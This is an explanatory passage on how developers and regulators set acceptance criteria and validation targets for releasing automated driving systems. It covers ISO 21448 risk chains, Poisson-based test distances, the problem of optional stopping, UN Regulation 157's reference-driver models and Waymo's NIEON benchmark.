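# Acceptance criteria and validation targets for releasing an automated driving system

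## What a release decision has to settle

Developers and public authorities use acceptance criteria and validation targets to decide whether an automated driving system (ADS) is safe enough to carry the public. An ADS is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task continuously, without a human driver. Developers keep changing the system, and every new version still poses some risk to the people in and around the vehicle. Before a version goes into service, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and be able to defend that judgement.

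Engineers in the car industry call the goal "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how their standards define safety. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that regulators also use the phrase consistently in UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, and in the EU's act 2022/1426. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and will count as adopted unless objections stop it within six months, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

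The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by "valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't measure this with an instrument, so someone has to state how much risk is tolerable and then turn that into pass-or-fail criteria for tests.

### The system, its limits and the version on trial

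In ISO's draft specification *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), the driving task includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

An ADS performs this task only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developers specified for it. These may include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the presence of other traffic, and the vehicle's own state, such as its speed or what its sensors can perceive. A safety claim means little without the ODD, since the same software might perform well on dry suburban streets and badly on a motorway in fog.

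How much a human can help depends on the level of automation, which the industry numbers from 0 to 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a driver watches the road and must step in when it errs. At level 3, the system does all the driving, and a "fallback-ready user" must take over on request. At level 4, the system also handles its own failures and the end of its ODD, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Everyone aboard, including anyone in the driver's seat, is then a passenger in ISO's sense, a person with no role in operating the vehicle.

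Makers of driver assistance have long relied on an argument that does not work for driverless cars. If a lane-keeping system tugs at the wheel for no reason, its maker can compare the tug to a gust of side wind and argue that drivers handle such gusts all the time. In a driverless car, nobody is holding the wheel. Remote staff may advise or even steer some vehicles, but their involvement can create new hazards, and ISO includes it in the scope of the safety analysis. When a driverless car makes a mistake, the people who can still prevent a crash are mostly outside the car and have no warning of the mistake.

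The decision-maker accepts or rejects a release candidate, which is one fixed configuration of software, hardware and vehicle for a stated use in a stated place. The standards have no exact equivalent. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the nearest term is "baseline", an approved version that serves as the starting point for later changes, while "candidate" means a product that closely resembles one already in operation. Fixing the configuration matters because test results describe the version that produced them. If the developer retrains the perception software halfway through a test campaign, a different system drove the kilometres before the change, and someone has to justify counting them.

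### Faults, and shortcomings of the intended function

A driverless car can endanger people in two quite different ways, and ISO has a standard for each.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a chip burning out or a programming error that makes the brake controller violate its specification. It sets out how to prevent or contain these malfunctions, on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified.

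ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers vehicles that are dangerous even when every part is in working order, a subject known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The danger can come from the specification, for example when it omits an uncommon road sign, or from limited performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. ISO calls both "functional insufficiencies" and considers them particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

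A tester can look for faults by comparing the system with its specification, but that comparison won't reveal what the specification leaves out. A release decision needs evidence about both faults and gaps in the specification, as well as about cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers. But most of the hard disputes about acceptable risk in automated driving are about SOTIF.

### From a misread sign to an injury

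A driverless car on a motorway might mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard, causing the van behind to run into it. ISO illustrates its terms with a similar case, in which an automatic emergency braking system makes the same mistake.

The car's perception software tends to confuse certain signs with vehicles. This weakness has no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scenario that causes the confusion, such as a sign at an odd angle in low sun. The car then brakes, which is a hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 does not define hazardous behaviour, so *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) proposes the definition "behaviour which can lead to a hazard". Failing to act also counts, as when a car does not slow down for a pedestrian.

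A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. Property damage alone is not harm under either ISO standard, although other safety standards count it. Unwarranted braking creates at least two hazards, a collision from behind and a fall by someone inside the vehicle.

Whether anyone gets hurt depends on more than the car. Engineers separate three factors, which ISO 21448 takes over from ISO 26262:

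- Severity is the extent of the injury. A van that hits the car at walking pace and a lorry that hits it at motorway speed produce very different results.
- Exposure concerns whether the car is in a situation where its behaviour can do harm. Hard braking on an empty road injures nobody outside the car.
- Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. In this case that mainly means the van driver, who may or may not be able to brake or swerve.

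Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO 21448 adds the probability of encountering a triggering condition. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has put safety measures in place, and it never reaches zero. *Risk Management Core* (2023) argues that even an ADS that behaves exactly as its developers specified carries some risk, because it moves among other traffic on open roads.

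### What is acceptable, and what a test must show

A release decision has to settle how much risk is acceptable and what test results would justify believing that a particular candidate system stays within that limit. People who discuss the safety of automated vehicles often conflate these two questions.

An acceptance criterion defines what risk is acceptable. It can be a rate that the developer derives from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. It can also be qualitative: a company might commit to reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or compare an effect on the vehicle with one that drivers already manage.

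A validation target is specific to a test. ISO's examples are an endurance run of a set number of hours without any hazardous behaviour, and a series of parking manoeuvres with at most one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity. Suppose the criterion for the braking car is a maximum rate of injuries from rear-end collisions. One target might be to drive a long distance on public roads without an unwarranted stop, with the distance calculated statistically from the tolerable rate. Another could be a pass mark in a simulation with many awkward signs. If the developer changes the test, the target changes but the criterion does not. One criterion may need several targets, and these may differ between markets.

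A candidate can pass its test and still be too dangerous, because it may have passed by luck or the test may have left out conditions that matter. The developer therefore has to justify that the chosen tests cover the situations the system will meet during its life. This is hard even for a single component. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection by laser sensors, reviews earlier research on performance targets and finds no study of whether a component that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another.

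ISO 21448 does not require developers to quantify risk. Putze and colleagues found that qualitative evaluations can satisfy all of its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy. But a developer that chooses a numerical acceptance criterion, such as a maximum probability of injury per hour, has to estimate that probability, along with the probabilities of at least some of the steps that lead from an error, such as a misread sign, to an injury.

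### The path through ISO 21448

The process begins with a specification of what the system should do. Analysts then ask how a vehicle built to that specification could endanger people, both inside and outside the ODD. They exclude a hazardous behaviour from further analysis only if every hazard it can create is either generally controllable or harmless. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard to unwarranted braking by an emergency braking system. This behaviour requires further analysis because it can cause rear-end collisions, which are neither generally controllable nor harmless. Analysts do not consider how often another vehicle is close behind at this stage.

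For every hazardous behaviour that remains in the analysis, the developer sets acceptance criteria for the residual risk. The developer then searches systematically for weaknesses that could produce the behaviour and conditions that could trigger it. For the braking car, the developer asks which signs, shadows or reflections the software might mistake for an obstacle. Analysts may revise the list of hazards or the criteria based on the findings.

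The developer then has to judge whether the current design can achieve safety. To do so, it must both keep the residual risk below the limit set by the acceptance criteria and avoid unreasonable risk to specific road users in every known scenario. If the design falls short, the developer modifies it, for example with a better sensor or a restriction on where the car may drive, and starts again from the new specification.

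Once the design looks adequate, the developer draws up a verification and validation strategy. The developer turns the acceptance criteria into validation targets by choosing test methods, setting a target for each, and explaining why these methods and targets would show that the criteria are met.

Testing covers known and unknown scenarios. Known scenarios are those that the analysis has identified as potentially hazardous. Engineers check sensing, planning and the controls separately and then test the whole vehicle, using a simulator or a test track for cases such as the awkward signs. Unknown scenarios are those nobody has thought of, so no one can write a test script for them. For these, ISO recommends exploratory driving in real traffic and long tests with a fleet. If the software also brakes for the picture of a car on the back of a lorry, which nobody has anticipated, engineers are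 likely to discover it through such driving.

Finally, reviewers examine the documents from all these stages, and the developer argues that the intended function is safe. The result is a recommendation on release that covers only functional insufficiencies, so whoever makes the final decision must also consider the evidence on faults and security.

The process continues after release. In the 2022 edition, ISO added a clause on the operation phase that calls for field monitoring. Among other things, the developer checks whether the residual risk estimate made at release was accurate. A run of rear-end collisions at one motorway exit would be a reason to reopen the analysis.

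### One scenario or the whole fleet

The two conditions on the design reflect two ways of looking at risk. Betschinske and colleagues call the risk in a single scene or scenario "microscopic", and the average risk that a system poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents, "macroscopic". Tests of selected scenarios address microscopic risk. To assess macroscopic risk, makers of driver assistance systems have traditionally relied on field testing, which means driving long distances on public roads and counting what goes wrong.

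A system can have a low average risk and still be dangerous in particular situations. Suppose a fleet brakes without cause once in a million kilometres, and nearly all of those stops happen at the same sign on the same motorway. The average may compare well with human driving, so the fleet could pass a criterion based on the average alone, but commuters who follow these cars past that sign every morning run a much higher risk than the average suggests. A system may also handle every staged scenario well and still have a poor average, because most of its dangerous moments arise in situations that nobody thought to stage.

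ISO 21448 calls for attention to both but leaves the choice of acceptance criteria to the developer, and people in the field disagree about what the decision should rest on. Some would set a tolerable rate of harm and require test evidence that the candidate stays below it. Others would require the ADS to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in the same situations. A company may instead set several criteria, none of them decisive alone, and have its own safety board weigh the results together. The 2026 UN regulation is based on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, which the developer submits to an approval authority for judgement.

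## A tolerable rate of harm, converted into a test distance

Some people want a tolerable rate of harm to settle the release decision. Under their proposal, the developer states how often harm may occur, calculates how far the candidate must drive to show that it stays below that rate, and then drives that distance. The candidate passes if it completes the drive without trouble.

The best argument for a numerical target is that it can be set before testing starts. By the end of a development programme, a company has spent a great deal of money and may have announced a launch date, so it has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. A target set in advance leaves less room for that. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, has the developer decide before testing on the validation target, the split between simulation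 and real driving, which behaviours count as events, and when the distance count resets to zero. The developer would be tempted to adjust any of these after poor test results.

A calculation is also easier to challenge than a board's judgement that the risk is acceptable, because someone who disagrees can point to the wrong input and work out how much it matters. The calculation can also be checked against real outcomes. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) points out that the expected harm eventually shows up in collisions, insurance claims and lawsuits.

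Other industries already work with such limits. Putze and colleagues note that catastrophic failures in civil aviation must occur less than once in a billion hours. The distance formula in ISO 21448 goes back to a nuclear case described in Littlewood and Wright's *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). A utility offered to demonstrate that the software for shutting down its reactor would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. To pass, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands in a row without a failure, which gives 99% confidence in that limit. The regulator's licensing process rested on qualitative arguments, and the test was an addition to it. The case is therefore a better precedent for fixing the pass rule in advance than for basing a release decision on the test result alone.

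### From injuries to hazardous behaviour

Serious injuries are so rare that counting them requires driving enormous distances. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (Madala, Erdos and colleagues, 2023) mentions criteria as low as 10⁻¹² incidents per hour or mile, with targets of around 10¹³ miles. Hazardous behaviour, such as unwarranted stops, is easier to count because most of it injures nobody, so it happens more often than injuries do. If the developer knows what fraction of unwarranted stops ends in a serious injury, it can convert a limit on serious injuries into a limit on stops.

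Annex C of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current ISO 21448, sets out the conversion. The annex is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance which developers need not follow. Its central equation is:

A = R × P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe)

A is the tolerable rate of harm, which developers usually take from average crash or fatality figures, according to *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022). R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. Each of the three probabilities is conditional on the step before it. For the car that brakes at a misread sign, they are:

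- P(exposed), the share of unwarranted stops that happen with another vehicle close enough behind to be in danger;
- P(not controlled), the share of those dangerous stops in which the driver behind fails to avoid a collision;
- P(severe), the share of those collisions that injure someone as badly as the criterion specifies.

The developer knows A and wants R, so it divides:

R = A / [P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe)]

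As an invented example, suppose A is 10⁻⁷ per km, or one serious injury in 10 million km, and each of the three probabilities is 0.1. Then one unwarranted stop in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, so R is 10⁻⁴ per km, which allows the car to brake without cause once in 10,000 km on average.

The worked example in the standard also uses artificial values, as Putze and colleagues point out, and takes the three probabilities as known from field data. Whether anyone can know them for a driverless car is disputed. If the developer used 0.05 for each instead of 0.1, the tolerable rate of unwarranted stops would rise eightfold and the test would shrink to an eighth of its length. Fixing the injury limit in advance therefore protects the result from pressure only if the developer also fixes and justifies these probabilities.

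There may also be more than one A. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing the safety of AI-based driving automation, gives the example of a separate upper limit on the crash rate for each severity class. A developer with several limits would calculate R for each and keep to the lowest.

### From a tolerable rate to a distance

The next step is to find out how far the car must drive to show that its rate of unwarranted stops is no higher than R. Suppose its true rate is exactly R. Over a distance d it will make R × d such stops on average, but the actual number varies by chance. ISO models this with the Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of seeing no event at all is then

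P(no events) = e^(−R × d)

A car with a higher rate has a smaller chance of a clean drive. The developer chooses α, the greatest chance it will accept of passing a system that is too risky, and makes the drive long enough to bring the probability down to α. Solving for the distance gives

d = −ln(α) / R

where ln is the natural logarithm. ISO uses α for the confidence level instead, so its version of the formula has ln(1 − α).

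With α at 0.05 and R at 10⁻⁴ per km, the system must drive about 30,000 km without an unwarranted stop. If the developer had counted serious injuries directly, A would replace R in the formula and the target would be about 30 million km. The factor of 1,000 between the two distances comes entirely from the three probabilities.

A car whose rate of harm exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a car that passes is within the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good such cars tend to be before anyone tests them. Betschinske and colleagues add that a test of this kind does not show how good the system actually is.

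The developer may also decide beforehand to tolerate an event or two. It then adds up the Poisson probabilities of zero, one or two events and lengthens the drive until the sum falls to α. For the same invented R, the distances are:

| Events allowed | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 km | 46,100 km |
| 1 | 47,400 km | 66,400 km |
| 2 | 63,000 km | 84,100 km |

Allowing no events gives the shortest test, though it also fails more of the good candidates.

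Betschinske and colleagues observe that ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, which is a gap in a method meant to be hard to manipulate. In the 2019 text, ISO notes that at 63% confidence the formula reduces to 1/R, here 10,000 km. That is a short test, but a car whose rate of harm is exactly at the limit would pass it 37% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the expected number of events grows in proportion to distance and that one event does not make another more likely. Neither assumption is safe if the test car passes the same confusing sign every morning. The test must also resemble the conditions the car will face in service, since 30,000 km on an empty motorway would reveal little about city streets. ISO's 2019 text includes a sample plan for an emergency braking system, with 50% of the data from daytime, 35% from night and 15% from dusk. In the plan, 60% of the data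 comes from speeds up to 40 km/h, and rain, fog and snow have set shares.

### The emergency-braking case

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental have condensed the ISO 21448 process into a general five-step model that the developer repeats for every hazardous behaviour. The developer evaluates the hazards, selects a benchmark (an existing risk for comparison), derives the acceptance criterion from it, translates the criterion into validation targets, and compares the test results with those targets.

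The group then applies these steps, in its base model, to unwarranted braking by an automatic emergency braking system. The benchmark comes from an example in the standard and requires that the system brake without cause no more often than human drivers run into the car in front. ISO doesn't name a principle behind this comparison, but the Darmstadt group reads it as a balance of risks, in which a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions must not create more opportunities for them than it could remove.

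Analysts derive the criterion from traffic statistics by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year. To be conservative, ISO suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which gives the lowest human collision rate the data allow. Two factors then adjust the result. The first, greater than 1, is a safety margin that makes the criterion stricter than the benchmark. The second, less than 1, corrects for collisions that happened because a driver braked for a good reason, which are not comparable with unwarranted braking. Leaving them out lowers the human rate.

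Suppose, again with invented figures, that vehicles in a country drive 600 billion km a year and have 240,000 rear-end collisions, half of them after justified braking. Excluding those leaves one comparable collision per 5 million km. With a safety factor of 2, the system may brake without cause once per 10 million km, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per km. The group tests this using the Poisson rule with no events allowed, so at α = 0.05 the car must drive 30 million km without an unwarranted intervention.

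This is the same distance that the earlier example required for counting injuries, because the base model treats every unwarranted braking as a collision. That makes the benchmark very cautious, but it is also generous in one respect, since emergency braking systems can't prevent every rear-end collision. The group suggests a further factor to allow for that. The three probabilities from Annex C are then applied as a refinement, which shortens the distance.

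The 2019 ISO text estimates such probabilities with a simulation in which one car follows another at the same speed and the lead car brakes for no reason, at up to 0.9 g. The gap between the cars and the following driver's reaction time vary from run to run according to known distributions. Many runs give the share of unwarranted brakings that end in a collision at each speed. Analysts multiply this share by the distance between human collisions to get the amount of driving data needed. If one braking in ten led to a collision at some speed, the 10 million km above would become 1 million. This calculation leaves out the factor −ln(α), so it corresponds to 63% confidence unless the analysts add a further margin. With the factor included at α = 0.05, the figure would be about 3 million km.

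ISO cautions that the target in this example is a theoretical basis for deciding on release. If a false alarm occurs in a customer's car, the company must judge separately whether to act, even when the overall rate is within the limit.

### When an event spoils the test

Suppose the braking car from the first example has covered 25,000 of its 30,000 km and then stops for a road sign. The table shows that 47,400 km with one event meets the same 5% standard, so the developer might want to keep driving to that distance.

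Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending a test after an event, because the longer distance is valid only if the developer chose it at the start. A developer that plans for 30,000 km and extends the drive after a failure gives a bad candidate a second way to pass. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of finishing the first distance without an event and a further 2.6% chance of having one event there and none in the extension, so its real chance of passing is 7.6%. If the developer is willing to extend again, to 63,000 km with two events, the chance rises to about 9.4%. Statisticians call this practice optional stopping. In the base model, a candidate fails if it has an early event. The developer may then have to modify the system, depending on how severe the event could have been, before starting a new test.

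Retaking the same test without changing anything is no better because, as Littlewood and Wright point out, any system will eventually pass if its owner keeps trying. A car exactly at the limit has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each attempt, so it will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright show that repairing the fault and restarting the original test distance from zero can be too lenient, even though the developer gets no credit for the driving before the failure. A failure early in the test is evidence of poor software, and perhaps of a poor development process, and restarting ignores that evidence. Littlewood and Wright calculate how much testing would justify the same confidence given everything observed so far. For the reactor software, their first rule requires 6,635 demands in total if there has been one failure. A failure on demand 1,000 therefore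 requires another 5,635 without failure, which is more than the original test. A failure on the last demand, number 4,602 in their calculation, requires only 2,033 more.

They were uneasy about that second figure, because a failed test should not make the next one easier. They proposed another rule, based on the probability that the system will run without failure for a stated period in the future. With one choice of values, even a failure on the last demand leads to a new test of 4,627 demands, slightly longer than the first. They acknowledged that neither rule covers a repair that makes the software worse.

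These rules don't give the same guarantee as the Darmstadt test. Littlewood and Wright use Bayesian statistics to update a belief about the failure rate from test results, whereas the Darmstadt test caps at 5% the chance that a system at or above the limit passes. Giving credit for driving before the failure, as their first rule does, raises that chance just as extending a test does. A developer that wants to keep the 5% has to test the repaired version as a new candidate, and Littlewood and Wright's point about early failures is a reason to make that test longer than the first. ISO cites their work in its 2019 text and warns that the additional testing after an early problem may exceed the original distance.

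The same text also allows reviewers to recommend "conditional acceptance" of a car that behaves hazardously during validation, if the developer has evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. This exception to the numerical limit may be sensible in a particular case, but it makes the decision depend on the judgement that a fixed limit was meant to constrain.

### Setting the target on a triggering condition

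A developer can go one step further back in the chain and test what sets off the hazardous behaviour. The rate of the behaviour is the rate at which the car meets the triggering condition, multiplied by the probability that it then behaves hazardously:

R = (rate of trigger) × P(hazardous behaviour given trigger)

ISO 21448 illustrates this with an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues. A car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road and has to detect and stop for stationary objects that occasionally appear. The limit is one collision in 100,000 km. Suppose road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 km, and detection tests show that the car misses fewer than one object in 1,000. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.001 gives fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions per km, which meets the limit.

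An error in either estimate could make the conclusion wrong. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, so a developer that wants 95% confidence overall must divide the allowed 5% chance of error between the two estimates.

As the car approaches an object, its perception software estimates the distance several times, and a collision happens only if every estimate within the braking zone is too long. Whatever causes an error in one image may well cause one in the next, so multiplying the error probabilities could understate the risk. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the estimates all fail together. Even then, the chance that all of them are too long is no greater than the chance of error in the most reliable single estimate, so limiting that one probability is enough for the safety argument.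 To prove that a system is unsafe, they assume independent errors, which favours the system, and show that the calculated rate still exceeds the limit.

This approach can greatly reduce the driving required. For a stricter limit of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, the same paper calculates a need for 15,922 detection trials and about 26,500 km of road survey, whereas a direct test would take about 2.3 million km without a collision. The trial and survey amounts give each of the two estimates at least an 80% chance of succeeding if the true values are half their limits. The two sets of data can also come from different sources, such as a laboratory for detection and public records for objects on the road. If the developer changes the perception software, it repeats the detection trials and keeps the road statistics. The paper presents this as a teaching example, and an easy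 one, since it treats unnecessary braking as harmless.

The same method applies to the car that misreads signs, where the only problem is unnecessary braking. Suppose that confusing signs are the only trigger and that the car meets at most one per 100 km. To stay within the invented limit of one unwarranted stop per 10,000 km, it may brake at no more than one such sign in 100. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate, the car has to pass 368 confusing signs without braking. On ordinary roads that would take nearly 37,000 km, which is longer than the original test. Splitting the limit this way helps only if engineers can stage the encounters on a track, replay recordings, or choose routes with many such signs. Betschinske and colleagues report a similar difficulty with emergency braking. They split the rate of false interventions into the rate of false collision predictions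 and the probability that such a prediction leads to braking, and they needed additional data to estimate that probability from road tests.

A real system has many triggers, and the sum of their contributions must be no more than R. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes setting an upper limit on the probability of misbehaviour for each set of hazardous conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends dividing an overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario, with a stated statistical confidence. The sum doesn't include triggers that nobody has identified, so the developer still has to look for them by driving on public roads.

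## Matching a competent and careful driver, scenario by scenario

A car can drive 30,000 km without an unwarranted stop and never encounter a child running out from behind a parked van. Some people would therefore base the release decision on defined scenarios. Testers put the system through each one, in simulation or on a track, and it passes if it does at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would.

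Testers can stage a rare danger as often as they like, at different speeds and distances. Reviewers can also inspect each result, which they can't do with a rate such as one event in 10,000 km. If the car hits a child in a test scenario, engineers can replay the run, see when the car detected the child and when it braked, and debate whether a human driver could have stopped.

The comparison with a human also has a basis in law. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines unreasonable risk more specifically than ISO does. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". To use this definition in a test, someone has to describe such a driver in numbers.

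### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

An annex to the regulation covers three dangerous events: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Analysts simulate a reference driver in many versions of each event. If the reference driver avoids a collision, that collision is "preventable" and the automated system must avoid it too. If the reference driver crashes, a collision does not count against the automated system, although UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that a human could not.

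The regulation also has a more direct rule for cut-ins. One condition in the original text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, is that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The competent and careful driver is the standard for situations that the specific rules do not cover.

UNECE offers two models of this driver. In a cut-in, the first one behaves as follows:

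- It ignores the other vehicle until that vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
- It takes 0.4 s to judge the risk.
- Another 0.75 s pass before the car begins to slow.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

This driver never swerves. It brakes only when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 s.

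Suppose a car is travelling 10 m/s faster than a van that cuts in ahead of it and holds its speed. If the driver could brake fully at once, the smallest gap at which it avoids the van would be

gap = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the closing speed, t the 1.15 s of perception and delay, and a the braking. The car closes 11.5 m before it starts to slow and another 6.6 m while braking, so the limit is about 18 m. The 0.6 s build-up adds nearly 3 m, which brings the limit under the regulation's full model to about 21 m. The gap counts from the moment the van leaves its normal wandering zone.

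If the van cuts in at 25 m and the candidate hits it, the candidate fails, because the reference driver would have avoided it with 4 m to spare. At 15 m the reference driver hits the van at a relative speed of about 9 m/s, so a collision there is unpreventable. An automated system that began braking after 0.5 s could avoid the van at gaps down to about 14.5 m, but the candidate does not have to match this to pass.

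At this closing speed, changing the assumed reaction time by a tenth of a second moves the limit by a metre. The choice of reaction time therefore determines which crashes a manufacturer is held responsible for.

### How the reference drivers compare with real ones

The second model in the regulation represents a driver who anticipates risk. It checks whether the other vehicle, if it keeps drifting sideways, will enter the car's path before the car has passed. It also compares the gap with a safe distance calculated from both speeds. If both checks indicate a risk, the model waits 0.75 s and then brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² for a mild risk and 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

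The second driver can react very early. Suppose the car is doing 90 km/h and a van in the next lane, 60 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side, is doing 54 km/h. Under the regulation's formulas, the second driver brakes at about 3.5 m/s² if the van drifts sideways at just 25 cm/s. The first driver would not brake yet, because the time to collision is 6 s.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. It used 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another vehicle cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both vehicles, then replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

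The first model reacted in 34 events and braked later than the human in 27 of them. The median delay was half a second. The model crashed three times, and all three crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways quickly. It waits 1.15 s however abrupt the cut-in is, whereas people tend to respond faster in more urgent situations. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one case it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away.

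The sample contained only near-crashes, so the humans had a perfect record by selection, which weakens the three crashes as evidence. The timing of the reactions is stronger evidence. Two thirds of these volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove no better than average and perhaps worse. A careful driver should therefore have reacted sooner than they did, but the first model generally reacted later.

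A manufacturer that chooses the first model may therefore get approval for a system that crashes where ordinary drivers would not. Under the second model, a system could fail for a crash that no human could have prevented, because the reference driver had already slowed for a drift that most people would ignore.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, built its own reference driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", as one who is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Nobody drives like this all the time, since everyone glances away now and then.

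Waymo's researchers fitted NIEON's response time to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. They found that response time rises roughly in a straight line with the time the surprising event takes to unfold, so NIEON reacts faster to an abrupt cut-in than to a gradual one. Varying the response time avoids the weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the first UN model. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering the whole line, and it uses a lower line for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

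The tests cover conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. For each scenario, Waymo simulates its own system and NIEON, then records whether a collision occurs and how likely it is to cause serious injury. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

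Waymo compares its system with NIEON in groups of scenarios. It sorts the scenarios into 35 "safety groups" by type of conflict and type of road user, and adds two overall groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the system must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. Waymo does not require its system to beat NIEON in every scenario, because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps the best result, an advantage no human has. A single total over all scenarios would be too lenient, because good results with cars could hide bad ones with cyclists.

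Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios. Some were added for dense cities, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck. The candidate release met the criterion, but it scored worse than the previous release in one group of pedestrian crossings. Engineers looked at the individual runs and found that the new version braked hard where the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, even though it produced more simulated collisions.

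Kusano and colleagues argue that NIEON is a demanding benchmark. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But Waymo itself chose the model, its strictness and the scenarios. Waymo does not rely on the comparison alone, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes collision avoidance as one of several testing programmes.

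### What the UN leaves to the manufacturer

The 2026 UN regulation on driverless systems also requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Negotiators have been drafting a separate document to explain what this means in practice. The United Kingdom proposed wording in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

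In a later version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the competent and careful driver is a general, technology-neutral concept for comparison. Manufacturers explain how they define this driver and apply the comparison, taking national differences into account. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or a combination, and the authority should not presume that any of these is better. If they use data on the driving population, they must select and interpret it appropriately.

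The results of Olleja and colleagues give good reason not to prescribe a driver model, since a faulty one written into law would affect every manufacturer. But without a prescribed model, two companies can meet the same legal standard with different drivers in mind, and an authority has to judge whether each choice is reasonable. The guidance will not settle this by itself, because a further proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs clarifies that the guidance adds no requirements and that its examples are not compulsory. Assessment against a competent and careful driver is on the agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs for a UN working group meeting on 7–11 December 2026.

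### Strict rules and tolerable rates

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, doubted that regulators should use a reference driver. The regulator would have to write a driving algorithm and then prove that it drives well. And if a system had to match that algorithm in every scenario, developers might end up copying it. The first objection still applies, but Waymo's grouping of scenarios addresses the second, because a system may do worse than NIEON in one scenario and make up for it in another in the same group.

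Myers and Saigol worked for Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, on a scenario database for approving vehicles. They wanted software to score the tests because there were too many for people to review by hand. Their scheme separates conduct that is never acceptable from outcomes that are acceptable if rare enough.

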